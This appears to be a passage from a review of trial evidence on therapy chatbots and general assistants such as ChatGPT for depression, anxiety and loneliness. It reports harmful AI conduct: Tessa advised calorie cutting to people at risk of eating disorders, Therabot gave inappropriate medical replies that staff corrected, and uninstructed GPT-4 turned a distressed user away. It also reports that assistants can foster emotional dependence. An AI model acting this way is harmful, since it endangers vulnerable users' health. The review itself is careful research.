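Suppose a trial does everything right and finds no serious harm. The true rate could still be above zero, because a small group may escape a rare event by luck. If each person has a probability *p* of the event, the chance that none of *N* people has it is:

chance of no events = (1 − p)^N

When a trial with *N* participants records no adverse events, the highest event rate reasonably compatible with that result is the rate *p* that would produce it only 5% of the time. The chance of recording no events is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

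If none of a trial's 300 participants has an event, the upper limit on the event rate is 3/300, or 1%. If one million similar people used the same tool for the same length of time, anywhere from zero to 10,000 events would be consistent with the trial.

*N* should count only people who used the tool and whose outcomes the researchers know. If half of the 300 people were controls, the limit rises to 2%, or 20,000 people in a million. If a quarter of the remaining 150 dropped out, it rises to about 2.7%. A single event among 300 users would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

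To rule out a rate of severe harm above one in 10,000, a trial would need 30,000 users with no such events. Published trials of therapy chatbots, including Therabot's, have enrolled far fewer people. Reports of severe harm among users of general assistants can therefore be consistent with finding none in any trial so far.

The rule also works only if future users resemble the participants and use the tool for the same length of time. A six-week trial that excluded suicidal people therefore can't provide an upper limit on the number of suicide attempts among a million unscreened users over a year.

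Some adverse events, such as self-harm among people with suicidal thoughts, also happen without the tool, so a large trial will almost always record some. Researchers then need a control group large enough to show a difference in rates. In the DBT trial, more than 6,000 people in each group were barely enough to detect a 29% increase.

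## Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Chatbots built for therapy reduce symptoms of depression about as much as other unguided tools. The average effect size is 0.31 in the largest recent review, which covers mostly scripted chatbots, and 0.21 in a review of generative ones. In individual trials of generative chatbots, results range from a sizeable benefit over a waiting list to no benefit.

### The pooled results

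Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots in the management of depressive and anxiety symptoms*, analysed 39 randomised trials, 31 of scripted chatbots and eight of generative ones. If 20% of people in the control groups respond, the review's effect size of 0.31 means one extra responder for every 10 users. An effect size of 0.21 would mean one for every 16.

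Three other reviews give separate results for generative chatbots. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared generative and scripted chatbots across 15 studies. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, 2025) pooled 14 trials. The newest review, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, covers 20 trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results.

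| Review | Type of chatbot | Studies | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | Mostly scripted | 39 | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Du and colleagues | Scripted | 9 | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Du and colleagues | Generative | 6 | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Zhang | Generative | 14 | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
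| Review summarised by Yesil | Generative | 20 | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

The reviews' average effects differ, but all the intervals for each symptom overlap, so the reviews don't contradict one another. The two smaller reviews of generative chatbots found larger average effects than the newest one, which covers the most trials. Du and colleagues included only three studies of generative chatbots for depression, and their interval ranges from serious harm to a very large benefit.

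The November 2026 review's evidence of a benefit for depression depends on how the confidence interval is calculated. The usual method treats the variation between trials as known. A stricter method allows for error in estimating that variation, which matters most when there are few trials and their results differ. This widens the interval to between −0.04 and 0.46, a range that includes zero (no effect). Sohn and colleagues also used the stricter method, but they had nearly twice as many trials, and their interval excluded zero.

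The reviews also mix chatbots with very different purposes. Sohn and colleagues' anxiety result includes a chatbot that taught Japanese women about fertility, and their depression result includes one that helped people with Parkinson's disease practise smiling and speaking. Zhang's trials include chatbots for English lessons and for explaining operations to patients. Zhang estimates that the true effect in a new, similar setting could be anywhere from −0.85 to 1.67, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

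Participants' health may explain some of the variation. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 (0.20 to 1.09) in clinical groups, 0.34 in people with milder problems, and 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) in everyone else. People with few symptoms have little room to improve, which is a more likely reason for this pattern than regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people answer again. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression could explain part of the pattern, but it should happen in the control groups as well.

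"Clinical" in this analysis means having any diagnosed or significant condition, including diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome and insomnia. Only two of the ten clinical trials recruited people because they were depressed. These were the Therabot trial and a trial of a version of Woebot in 17 adolescents. The analysis therefore does not show that chatbots work best for severe depression.

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. Sohn and colleagues also found signs that some trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished. In the November 2026 review, only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias. The true average effect is therefore probably somewhat below 0.31.

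### Generative and scripted chatbots compared

General assistants are generative chatbots. Sohn and colleagues found no clear difference in how well generative and scripted chatbots work, but they had only eight trials of generative ones and could have missed a substantial difference. An earlier review they cite found that generative chatbots relieved distress more than scripted ones did.

Comparing the two types within one trial would be more reliable. Campellone and colleagues did this with Woebot and found that the generative version preserved users' experience of the chatbot and their relationship with it. But their trial was exploratory and focused on safety and user experience, so it is weak evidence about which version reduces symptoms more.

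Chatbots look much more effective when compared with little or no intervention than when compared with other chatbots. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 review of trials in university students, found an effect on depression of 0.41 in three comparisons with inactive or low-intensity controls. It found no clear benefit in two comparisons with another conversational program, though the interval extended more than half a standard deviation in each direction. Kuta likewise found no clear difference between a generative therapy chatbot and ChatGPT.

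Much of the benefit may come from having a responsive conversation, whatever its therapeutic content. Zhang's review offers some support for this, since chatbots that mainly provided company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for those that mainly helped with a task. If that difference were real, it would be encouraging for general assistants, which many people use simply to talk.

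But Zhang's "task" group included the chatbots that taught English and explained surgery, which nobody would expect to relieve depression. The groups also came from different trials with different participants. The comparison therefore doesn't show that sympathetic conversation works better than CBT exercises. To test that, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot with and without the exercises.

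### Therabot

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, Dartmouth College's generative chatbot app, in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 210 US adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to CTBH, a Dartmouth research centre. They gave 106 people Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

Participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that 142 had depression and about 60% of the sample had a university degree. Only seven people dropped out over eight weeks, so missing answers can't explain much of the result.

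Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a reposted news report, reports that depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list when treatment ended at four weeks. By eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot's advantage was therefore about 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 points at eight. Anxiety, measured on a different scale from the GAD-7, also fell about two points further with Therabot at both times.

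Therabot's effect on depression is large for software. In the network meta-analysis of depression courses, guided courses lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.3 points more than a waiting list, and unguided ones by 2.5 points more. But with about 70 depressed people in each group, Therabot's result has a margin of error of nearly two points, so Therabot could be no better than an unguided course.

Therabot's advantage would probably also have been smaller against usual care. In the network analysis, courses looked 1.6 points better against a waiting list than against usual care. If the gap is the same for chatbots, Therabot would lower scores by about two points more than usual care does, which would still be a useful benefit.

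CTBH reports that 95% of participants used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages, and that the app prompted them every day. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average use of about six hours. Someone who opens a general assistant gets no daily prompt and may never spend that long talking to it about their mood.

Sohn and colleagues report that staff also watched the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of concerns about a participant's safety, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The 106 users sent 260 messages each, so staff made about one correction for every 2,100 messages. That rate is low per message, but it amounts to about one correction for every eight users. At the same rate, a million people using the chatbot for as long would need about 120,000 corrections.

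People were ready to intervene during the Therabot trial, so it can't show what would have happened without them. Most of the 13 bad replies might have done no harm, but one left uncorrected could have seriously harmed someone at risk of an eating disorder. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

Heinz and colleagues' counts are also unusually informative, because Sohn and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 trials they reviewed reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative review, found no serious adverse events that researchers had attributed directly to a chatbot. That is only mildly reassuring, because the studies it covers reported harms inconsistently.

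### Kai

In the largest of these trials, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of the generative chatbot Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, or a waiting list. Kai combines guided exercises from CBT and other therapies with free conversation, so it is closer to a general assistant than a fixed course is.

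After 12 weeks, anxiety had improved 2.2 points more on the GAD-7 with Kai than with either group therapy or the waiting list. Depression had improved 2.0 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

A companion paper by the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), gives the average scores for 977 students:

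| | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety at the start (GAD-7) | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Anxiety after 12 weeks | 6.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | 7.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Depression after 12 weeks | 6.7 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among students using Kai, and more than half of Kai's advantage came from rising anxiety in the other two groups. Students were assigned at random, so the other groups show roughly what would have happened to Kai's users without it, and their rising anxiety doesn't invalidate the result. The trial ran from April to October 2025, which included Israel's war with Iran in June, so Kai may have protected students from a general rise in anxiety.

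Group therapy surprisingly did not reduce anxiety, even though students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, 91% said the sessions had helped, and they ended up less depressed than students on the waiting list. The comparison shows that Kai did better on anxiety than this particular group programme in this period, not that it does better than group therapy in general. On depression, the difference between Kai and group therapy was 0.7 points and could have been due to chance.

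The recovery rates also look odd. Among students who began with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more, 57% of those using Kai fell below 10, compared with 10% in group therapy and 7% on the waiting list. Ordinary fluctuation should normally bring more of the controls below the threshold, and 54% of controls did fall below the threshold on the post-traumatic stress questionnaire. The low recovery rate among controls on the GAD-7 makes Kai look exceptionally good and may not recur in another trial.

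Three months later, students who had used Kai still scored 2.0 points lower on the GAD-7 and 1.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than those on the waiting list, but only 64% of the students answered. Among those who had begun with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, 51% of Kai's users now scored below 10, compared with 37% of those on the waiting list, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial also wasn't independent of the product. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* identifies the lead researcher as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. According to a university news release on EurekAlert!, Kai also had a human support team that was available at all hours and received alerts when the software detected acute distress.

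Lonely students seemed to benefit more. Kai's effect on anxiety was 2.9 points among students with high loneliness and 1.1 points among those with low loneliness. The loneliest students also spent about twice as long with Kai, 124 minutes a week compared with 61. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that these students improved more because they used Kai more, but the researchers added that analysis after planning the trial. Students may instead have kept writing to Kai because they found it helpful.

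Loneliness also predicted greater relief from anxiety in group therapy, so the pattern may have little to do with AI. Symptom scores don't show whether a lonely student who spent two hours a week with Kai saw more or less of other people. Shoshani and colleagues say that relying on AI could discourage human relationships.

### Trials that found no benefit

A large American trial tested a generative chatbot for questions about pregnancy and infant care. The chatbot was not built as therapy, so any emotional benefit could come only as a side effect of help with something else. In that respect, it is a closer match to a general assistant. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results from *JAMA Network Open*.

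The researchers enrolled 400 people from racial or ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to the chatbot and half received a children's book every month. After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.1 points higher than the book group on the GAD-7 anxiety scale (−0.8 to 1.0) and 0.2 points lower on the PHQ-9 depression scale (−1.1 to 0.6).

These intervals make an average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. But an unguided depression course lowers PHQ-9 scores by only about one point more than usual care, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a benefit of that size. Participants didn't have to be distressed to join, and their result resembles the effect of 0.07 that Sohn and colleagues found in non-clinical groups. We can infer little from it about someone who turns to a chatbot because they feel desperate.

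Participants who used the chatbot more slept longer but were more anxious. Anxious parents may have asked more questions, or the answers may have given them more to worry about. The trial can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomly assign people to heavier or lighter use. The same problem makes it hard to interpret Kai's results, where heavier users improved more.

*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports another discouraging result, from a trial that offered Wysa, a mostly scripted CBT chatbot, to some people in London who were waiting for NHS therapy. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points both with Wysa and without it. However, the trial began with only 76 people and lost 30 of them, so the margin of error is roughly three points. Wysa's true effect could therefore be as large as Therabot's, or Wysa could be considerably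 worse than going without it.

Only 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part. The invited patients had already sought human therapy, so many may have had little interest in a chatbot while they waited.

### Therapeutic alliance with software

Therapists call their working relationship with a patient the "alliance". It has three parts: a personal bond, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks to achieve them. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that yields an average score from 1 to 5.

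Therabot's users gave it a score of about 3.6. Dartmouth describes their trust in it as comparable to working with a mental health professional, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist. People may also judge software by a different standard and score it highly because it did better than they expected.

Generated replies don't seem necessary for a score like this. In *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, 1,205 users gave Wysa an average of 3.64. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but Yesil reports that the November 2026 review also found no advantage in alliance for generative chatbots over other conversational tools.

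Wysa's users rated their bond with the chatbot higher (about 4.0) than their agreement with it on tasks (3.3). General assistants can easily sound warm but usually set no goals or tasks, so a user might feel close to one without working towards anything in particular.

A strong alliance may also be partly a result of improvement. Kai users who reported a stronger alliance improved more, but people who feel better have reason to think well of whatever they were using. A working relationship can form without clear improvement, as in *Anna vs. Judith*. To find out whether the relationship itself helps, researchers could randomly vary a chatbot's warmth while keeping its exercises the same.

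### Tessa and the problem of updates

Tessa was a scripted chatbot designed to prevent eating disorders. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested it in a trial of 700 women at high risk, which Sohn and colleagues include in their review. Over six months, women who were offered Tessa became slightly less concerned about their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

The US National Eating Disorders Association later offered Tessa to the public. In 2023, the association took the chatbot offline because users reported that it had recommended cutting calories and regularly checking their weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. The researchers had designed Tessa to give only prewritten replies, but Cass, the company that ran it, had since added a feature that answered questions with generative AI.

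The women in the trial never used that feature, so the trial provided no evidence that it was safe. But the product had the same name and purpose, so an organisation choosing a chatbot could easily have taken the published result as evidence for the version it was getting.

The problem is worse for general assistants because companies replace the underlying models every few months, while trials take years. The maternal health trial enrolled its first participants in October 2023 and published its results in November 2026. By then, the leading assistants ran on models several generations newer than those available when the trial began.

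Old results can still be useful. If a chatbot helps because it teaches people to plan activities, a new model that teaches the same skill will probably help too. Evidence of safety is likely to go out of date faster, because a single new feature can introduce a kind of mistake the tested version could not make. Running a new trial for every update would be impractical, but before releasing each version, a company could check it for known dangerous replies, such as diet advice to someone with an eating disorder.

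## Trials of general assistants

ChatGPT seems to ease symptoms of depression about as much as an unguided programme, or somewhat less. This estimate comes from only two trials that compared it with no treatment. In larger trials, people who talked to an assistant about personal problems did no better than people who talked to it about hobbies or politics. None of the trials recruited psychiatric patients or followed people for much longer than a month, so there is little evidence about severe depression or lasting benefits.

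### ChatGPT compared with no treatment

Kuta's trial compared ChatGPT with a generative therapy chatbot and a control group, and had 147 participants. Their average age was 38, nearly three-quarters were women, and the trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. The ChatGPT group used the free app between late 2024 and early 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model once a user reached the message limit. Kuta told this group to talk to ChatGPT as if it were a therapy chatbot, and told the control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

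The effects after three weeks, compared with the control group, were:

| Outcome | ChatGPT | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| Depression and its effect on daily life (ODSIS) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) |

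ChatGPT's effect amounts to 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. In the network meta-analysis of internet courses, unguided courses also lowered scores by 2.5 points more than a waiting list did. Kuta's control group was effectively a waiting list too, because everyone in the trial was due to get the therapy chatbot after the three weeks.

The result is fragile, however. ChatGPT had no clear effect on scores for the second depression questionnaire, anxiety or well-being. The intervals for those three outcomes all include an effect of 0.44, so the four results are compatible. But with four outcomes, there is up to an 8% chance that at least one would differ this clearly by luck. Kuta also treated the comparison between ChatGPT and the control group as exploratory.

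Many people also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 40% of the ChatGPT group didn't answer the final questionnaire, while one of its tables lists dropout as 47%. Either figure is about twice the average dropout rate that Jabir and colleagues found in chatbot trials. People who began with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay, so the final answers may come disproportionately from people who expected a chatbot to help.

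The therapy chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.2 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 2.2 points worse to 2.6 points better. The chatbot might have done better if people had used it more. Only 39% of its group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and Kuta suggests that the extra steps to access the app put people off. But the real gap in completion may be smaller, because the app logged people's sessions, whereas the ChatGPT group only had to confirm each week that they had done theirs.

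Kuta recruited some participants through a wellness app owned by the therapy chatbot's parent company. Any bias from this would probably favour the therapy chatbot, so it is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT did about as well.

A trial more than three times as large was less favourable to ChatGPT. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to ChatGPT, an educational e-book, a waiting list, or Nancy, a chatbot built on a language model specialised for counselling. After 28 days, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 2.1 points further with Nancy than with ChatGPT (0.6 to 3.7), and GAD-7 scores 1.6 points further (0.1 to 3.1).

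Zhu and colleagues compared each of the other groups with Nancy, but subtraction gives a rough comparison of ChatGPT with the waiting list. Nancy beat the waiting list by 2.95 PHQ-9 points and ChatGPT by 2.13, so ChatGPT beat the waiting list by about 0.8 points. The same calculation gives 0.3 points for anxiety. If the margin of error is about 1.5 points, as in the trial's other comparisons, ChatGPT's effect on depression could be from 0.7 points worse than the waiting list to 2.3 points better.

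The ChatGPT group did better than the e-book group by a much larger 3.7 points, but the e-book group did 2.9 points worse than the waiting list. It is hard to see why reading about mental health would have that effect. In RESiLIENT, people who read health information improved slightly more than people who waited. Some participants may have been disappointed to get a book instead of a chatbot, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large. The e-book comparison is therefore a poor measure of ChatGPT's benefit, and the strange result raises some doubt about the rest of the trial.

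Participants rated Nancy and ChatGPT as almost equally empathetic, so greater warmth probably doesn't explain why Nancy's users improved more. Nancy's therapeutic content may have helped, as the lessons did in RESiLIENT. Kuta's trial doesn't contradict that explanation, because its interval includes a two-point advantage for the therapy chatbot.

### The same model with and without instructions

Developers can change an assistant's behavior with written instructions, without altering the underlying model. *Conversational AI Agents for Mental Well-Being* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial of this approach with 60 women in Afghanistan. All spoke English, had studied beyond high school, and reported low or moderate well-being.

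In January 2024, 20 of the women talked for an hour to GPT-4 with no special instructions. Another 20 talked to GPT-4 with instructions to listen, avoid judging, and not press them about traumatic memories. The other 20 waited. Researchers watched the conversations live to keep participants safe. They measured anxiety and depression on a combined scale from 0 to 42, where higher is worse:

| | Before | One week later | Change |
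|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The women who used uninstructed GPT-4 got worse, but so did the women on the waiting list, and the two groups ended up with almost the same score. Scores rose 1.5 points more with GPT-4, but the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so the trial can't show whether using it was better or worse than waiting.

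The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is clearer. The change in the women's scores was 5.75 points better with the supportive instructions, though part of this is because the groups started with different scores. An effect this large from one hour of conversation would probably be smaller in a bigger trial.

The replies suggest one reason for the difference. When a user mentioned feeling depressed, GPT-4 without instructions said it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggested a professional or someone she trusted. The instructed version also recommended professional help, but first acknowledged the feeling and then offered to keep talking. Being turned away may be especially discouraging in a country where mental health care is scarce and stigmatised.

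In a related experiment, 60 Afghan women talked to standard GPT-4 or one of two modified versions (Wang, Sahab and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the Impact of AI Conversational Agents on the Mental Health*). The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether standard GPT-4 is better than nothing.

### Discussing problems or something else

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has run two much larger trials in the general population. Both compared conversations about personal matters with conversations about something else. They therefore test whether discussing a problem with an assistant helps, but not whether using an assistant at all does.

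The first trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a ninth talked about hobbies or interests. Across the eight groups, the researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice, and whether they included personal details about the user.

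Two to three weeks later, about 76% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. More than 60% said they followed it even when a language model had rated the advice as high-stakes. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers.

Following the advice didn't produce a lasting benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people in the advice groups felt slightly worse than those in the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined well-being score (interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 (interval 0.07 worse to 0.04 better), and well-being in both groups had roughly returned to its starting level.

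People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people already motivated to change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

When GPT-4o had personal details about participants, slightly more of them followed its advice (78% compared with 74%), and the group's well-being was 0.05 higher at follow-up (0.01 to 0.08). This only brought them level with the hobby group. Assistants that remember months of conversations might benefit more from personal details, because GPT-4o had only survey answers.

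Twenty minutes of advice is unlikely to match a six-week course, but this trial is closer to ordinary use than a course is if most emotional support from assistants comes in isolated conversations.

The second trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), lasted much longer. It recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal topics with the model, and half debated UK politics.

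At the end of the trial, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11), which is too small for most people to notice. It would be about a third of a point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as they did in the pooled internet CBT trials.

The emotional conversations may not have done any harm. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who talked to the model only once. People who had discussed emotional topics for a month had almost the same emotional health as this group, and the political group had slightly better emotional health. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity to do something more beneficial. But the comparison with people who talked to the model once is weaker than the one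 between topics, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

Kirk and colleagues also varied how warm the model was, which helps test whether a bond with a chatbot is itself therapeutic. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal, or more formal and distant. People felt better understood by the warmer versions, by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but their emotional health was no different (−0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The result might differ for distressed people, or if warmth encouraged users to do helpful exercises.

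### Loneliness and dependence

A person can become less depressed but rely more on the software, so some trials also measured loneliness and attachment. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o through ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked.

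The most widely repeated finding from this trial is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign how much each person used ChatGPT. Someone who broke up with a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their loneliness at the start would not correct for that.

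The differences between randomly assigned groups were much smaller. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4 than those who could choose any topic, but 0.06 points less dependent on ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for daily use, which the assignment itself had changed, so even these aren't purely experimental. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes typing. If talking for longer makes people lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the harm that a voice causes. The adjusted results compare people who used each version for the same time, but a company deciding whether to add a voice would need to know the total effect, including any effect of longer use.

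Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

Kirk and colleagues found more evidence of attachment. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on a 0-to-100 reliance scale than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics reduced dependence, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared personal topics with a free choice of topic, which could also include personal problems, and the two teams asked different questions.

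Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, even though they liked them less. About 23% showed this pattern, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. Discussing emotional rather than political topics produced one extra case for every 23 people. The pattern isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and the four-week trial was too short to show whether these people later lose control of their use.

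Talking to a chatbot may do little for loneliness even when it improves mood. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students in Canada. Each student either texted another student, chatted with a generative chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and about 2% in each of the other groups.

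In the short term, the students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after journaling. Sam was also more empathetic than the human partners. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it, which a chatbot doesn't allow. A new student can also become a real friend, an advantage that may not apply to housebound people with few chances to meet anyone.

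In another trial, 625 active ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (Kraut and Yang, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). Compared with those who stopped for one day, those who stopped for 14 became less lonely and spent more time with other people. The difference in loneliness was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it was still there two weeks after people started using AI again.

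This supports the idea that using assistants can increase loneliness, and it doesn't rely on a correlation. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They said they asked other people for help with tasks when they didn't have it, which is different from giving up a source of comfort. People who depend on an assistant during a crisis might feel worse if they lost it.

### What the trials can show about harm

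Kuta reports no adverse events or safety incidents. But at most 36 people in the ChatGPT group completed the final questionnaire, so by the rule of three the true rate of any given event could be as high as 8%.

Luettgau and colleagues measured average changes and also counted the individuals who got worse. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of people in every group had a marked rise in depression or anxiety on two-question scales. The hobby group had about 250 people, so the margin of error for comparing it with all the advice groups combined is about three percentage points. The trial could therefore have missed an increase caused by the advice, for example from 7% to 9%. The hobby group also talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how many people would have got worse without one.

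Participants also had more protection than ordinary ChatGPT users. A separate model checked GPT-4o's replies and replaced any it flagged as harmful before the participant saw them. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one of these.

That figure could be too low or too high. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so they could have missed harmful ones the filter didn't flag. The experts who rated the examples used to train the filter often disagreed about how harmful a reply was, so some of the 22 people might have seen only clumsy advice.

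In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, but they used it only for technical problems. Yet those who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed political ones. People can hardly report a difference that small, since they don't know how they would have felt otherwise. A button is therefore better suited to reporting a disturbing reply than a gradual decline in emotional health.

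### How the results compare with the prediction

| Trial | People | Assistant | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta | 147 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 3 weeks | No treatment | Depression 2.5 PHQ-9 points lower |
| Zhu and colleagues | 501 | ChatGPT | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Depression about 0.8 PHQ-9 points lower |
| Sahab and colleagues | 60 | GPT-4 without instructions | 1 hour | Waiting list | No clear difference after a week |
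| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | GPT-4o | 20 minutes | Talking about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Llama 3.1, adjusted for warmth | 4 weeks | Talking about politics | Emotional health slightly worse |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 4 weeks | Free choice of topic | Slightly lonelier with personal topics |
| Kraut and Yang | 625 | AI assistants people already used | 2 weeks | Stopping for one day | Less lonely after stopping for two weeks |

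Only the trials by Kuta and by Zhu and colleagues can test the predicted benefit for depression, because they compared several weeks of ChatGPT with no treatment. Their average result, weighted by precision, is a benefit of about 1.4 PHQ-9 points (0.1 to 2.6). This is an effect size of about 0.28, the same as the average in trials of phone apps, most of which also used inactive controls. Unguided courses beat a waiting list by more, 2.5 points, but that figure is just inside the interval.

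The close match with the app trials is partly luck. There are only two trials, so one more result could change the average a lot, and the margin of error for Zhu and colleagues' result is an estimate. The evidence fits a small benefit well, but it doesn't show whether an assistant works as well as a good course or barely works.

The benefit would probably be smaller against usual care, and it would disappear if the two controls differed by 1.6 points, as they did for courses. But many people who turn to an assistant don't have the medication or appointments that usual care can include. For someone who has no other help and isn't waiting for any, the benefit is probably between zero and 1.4 points.

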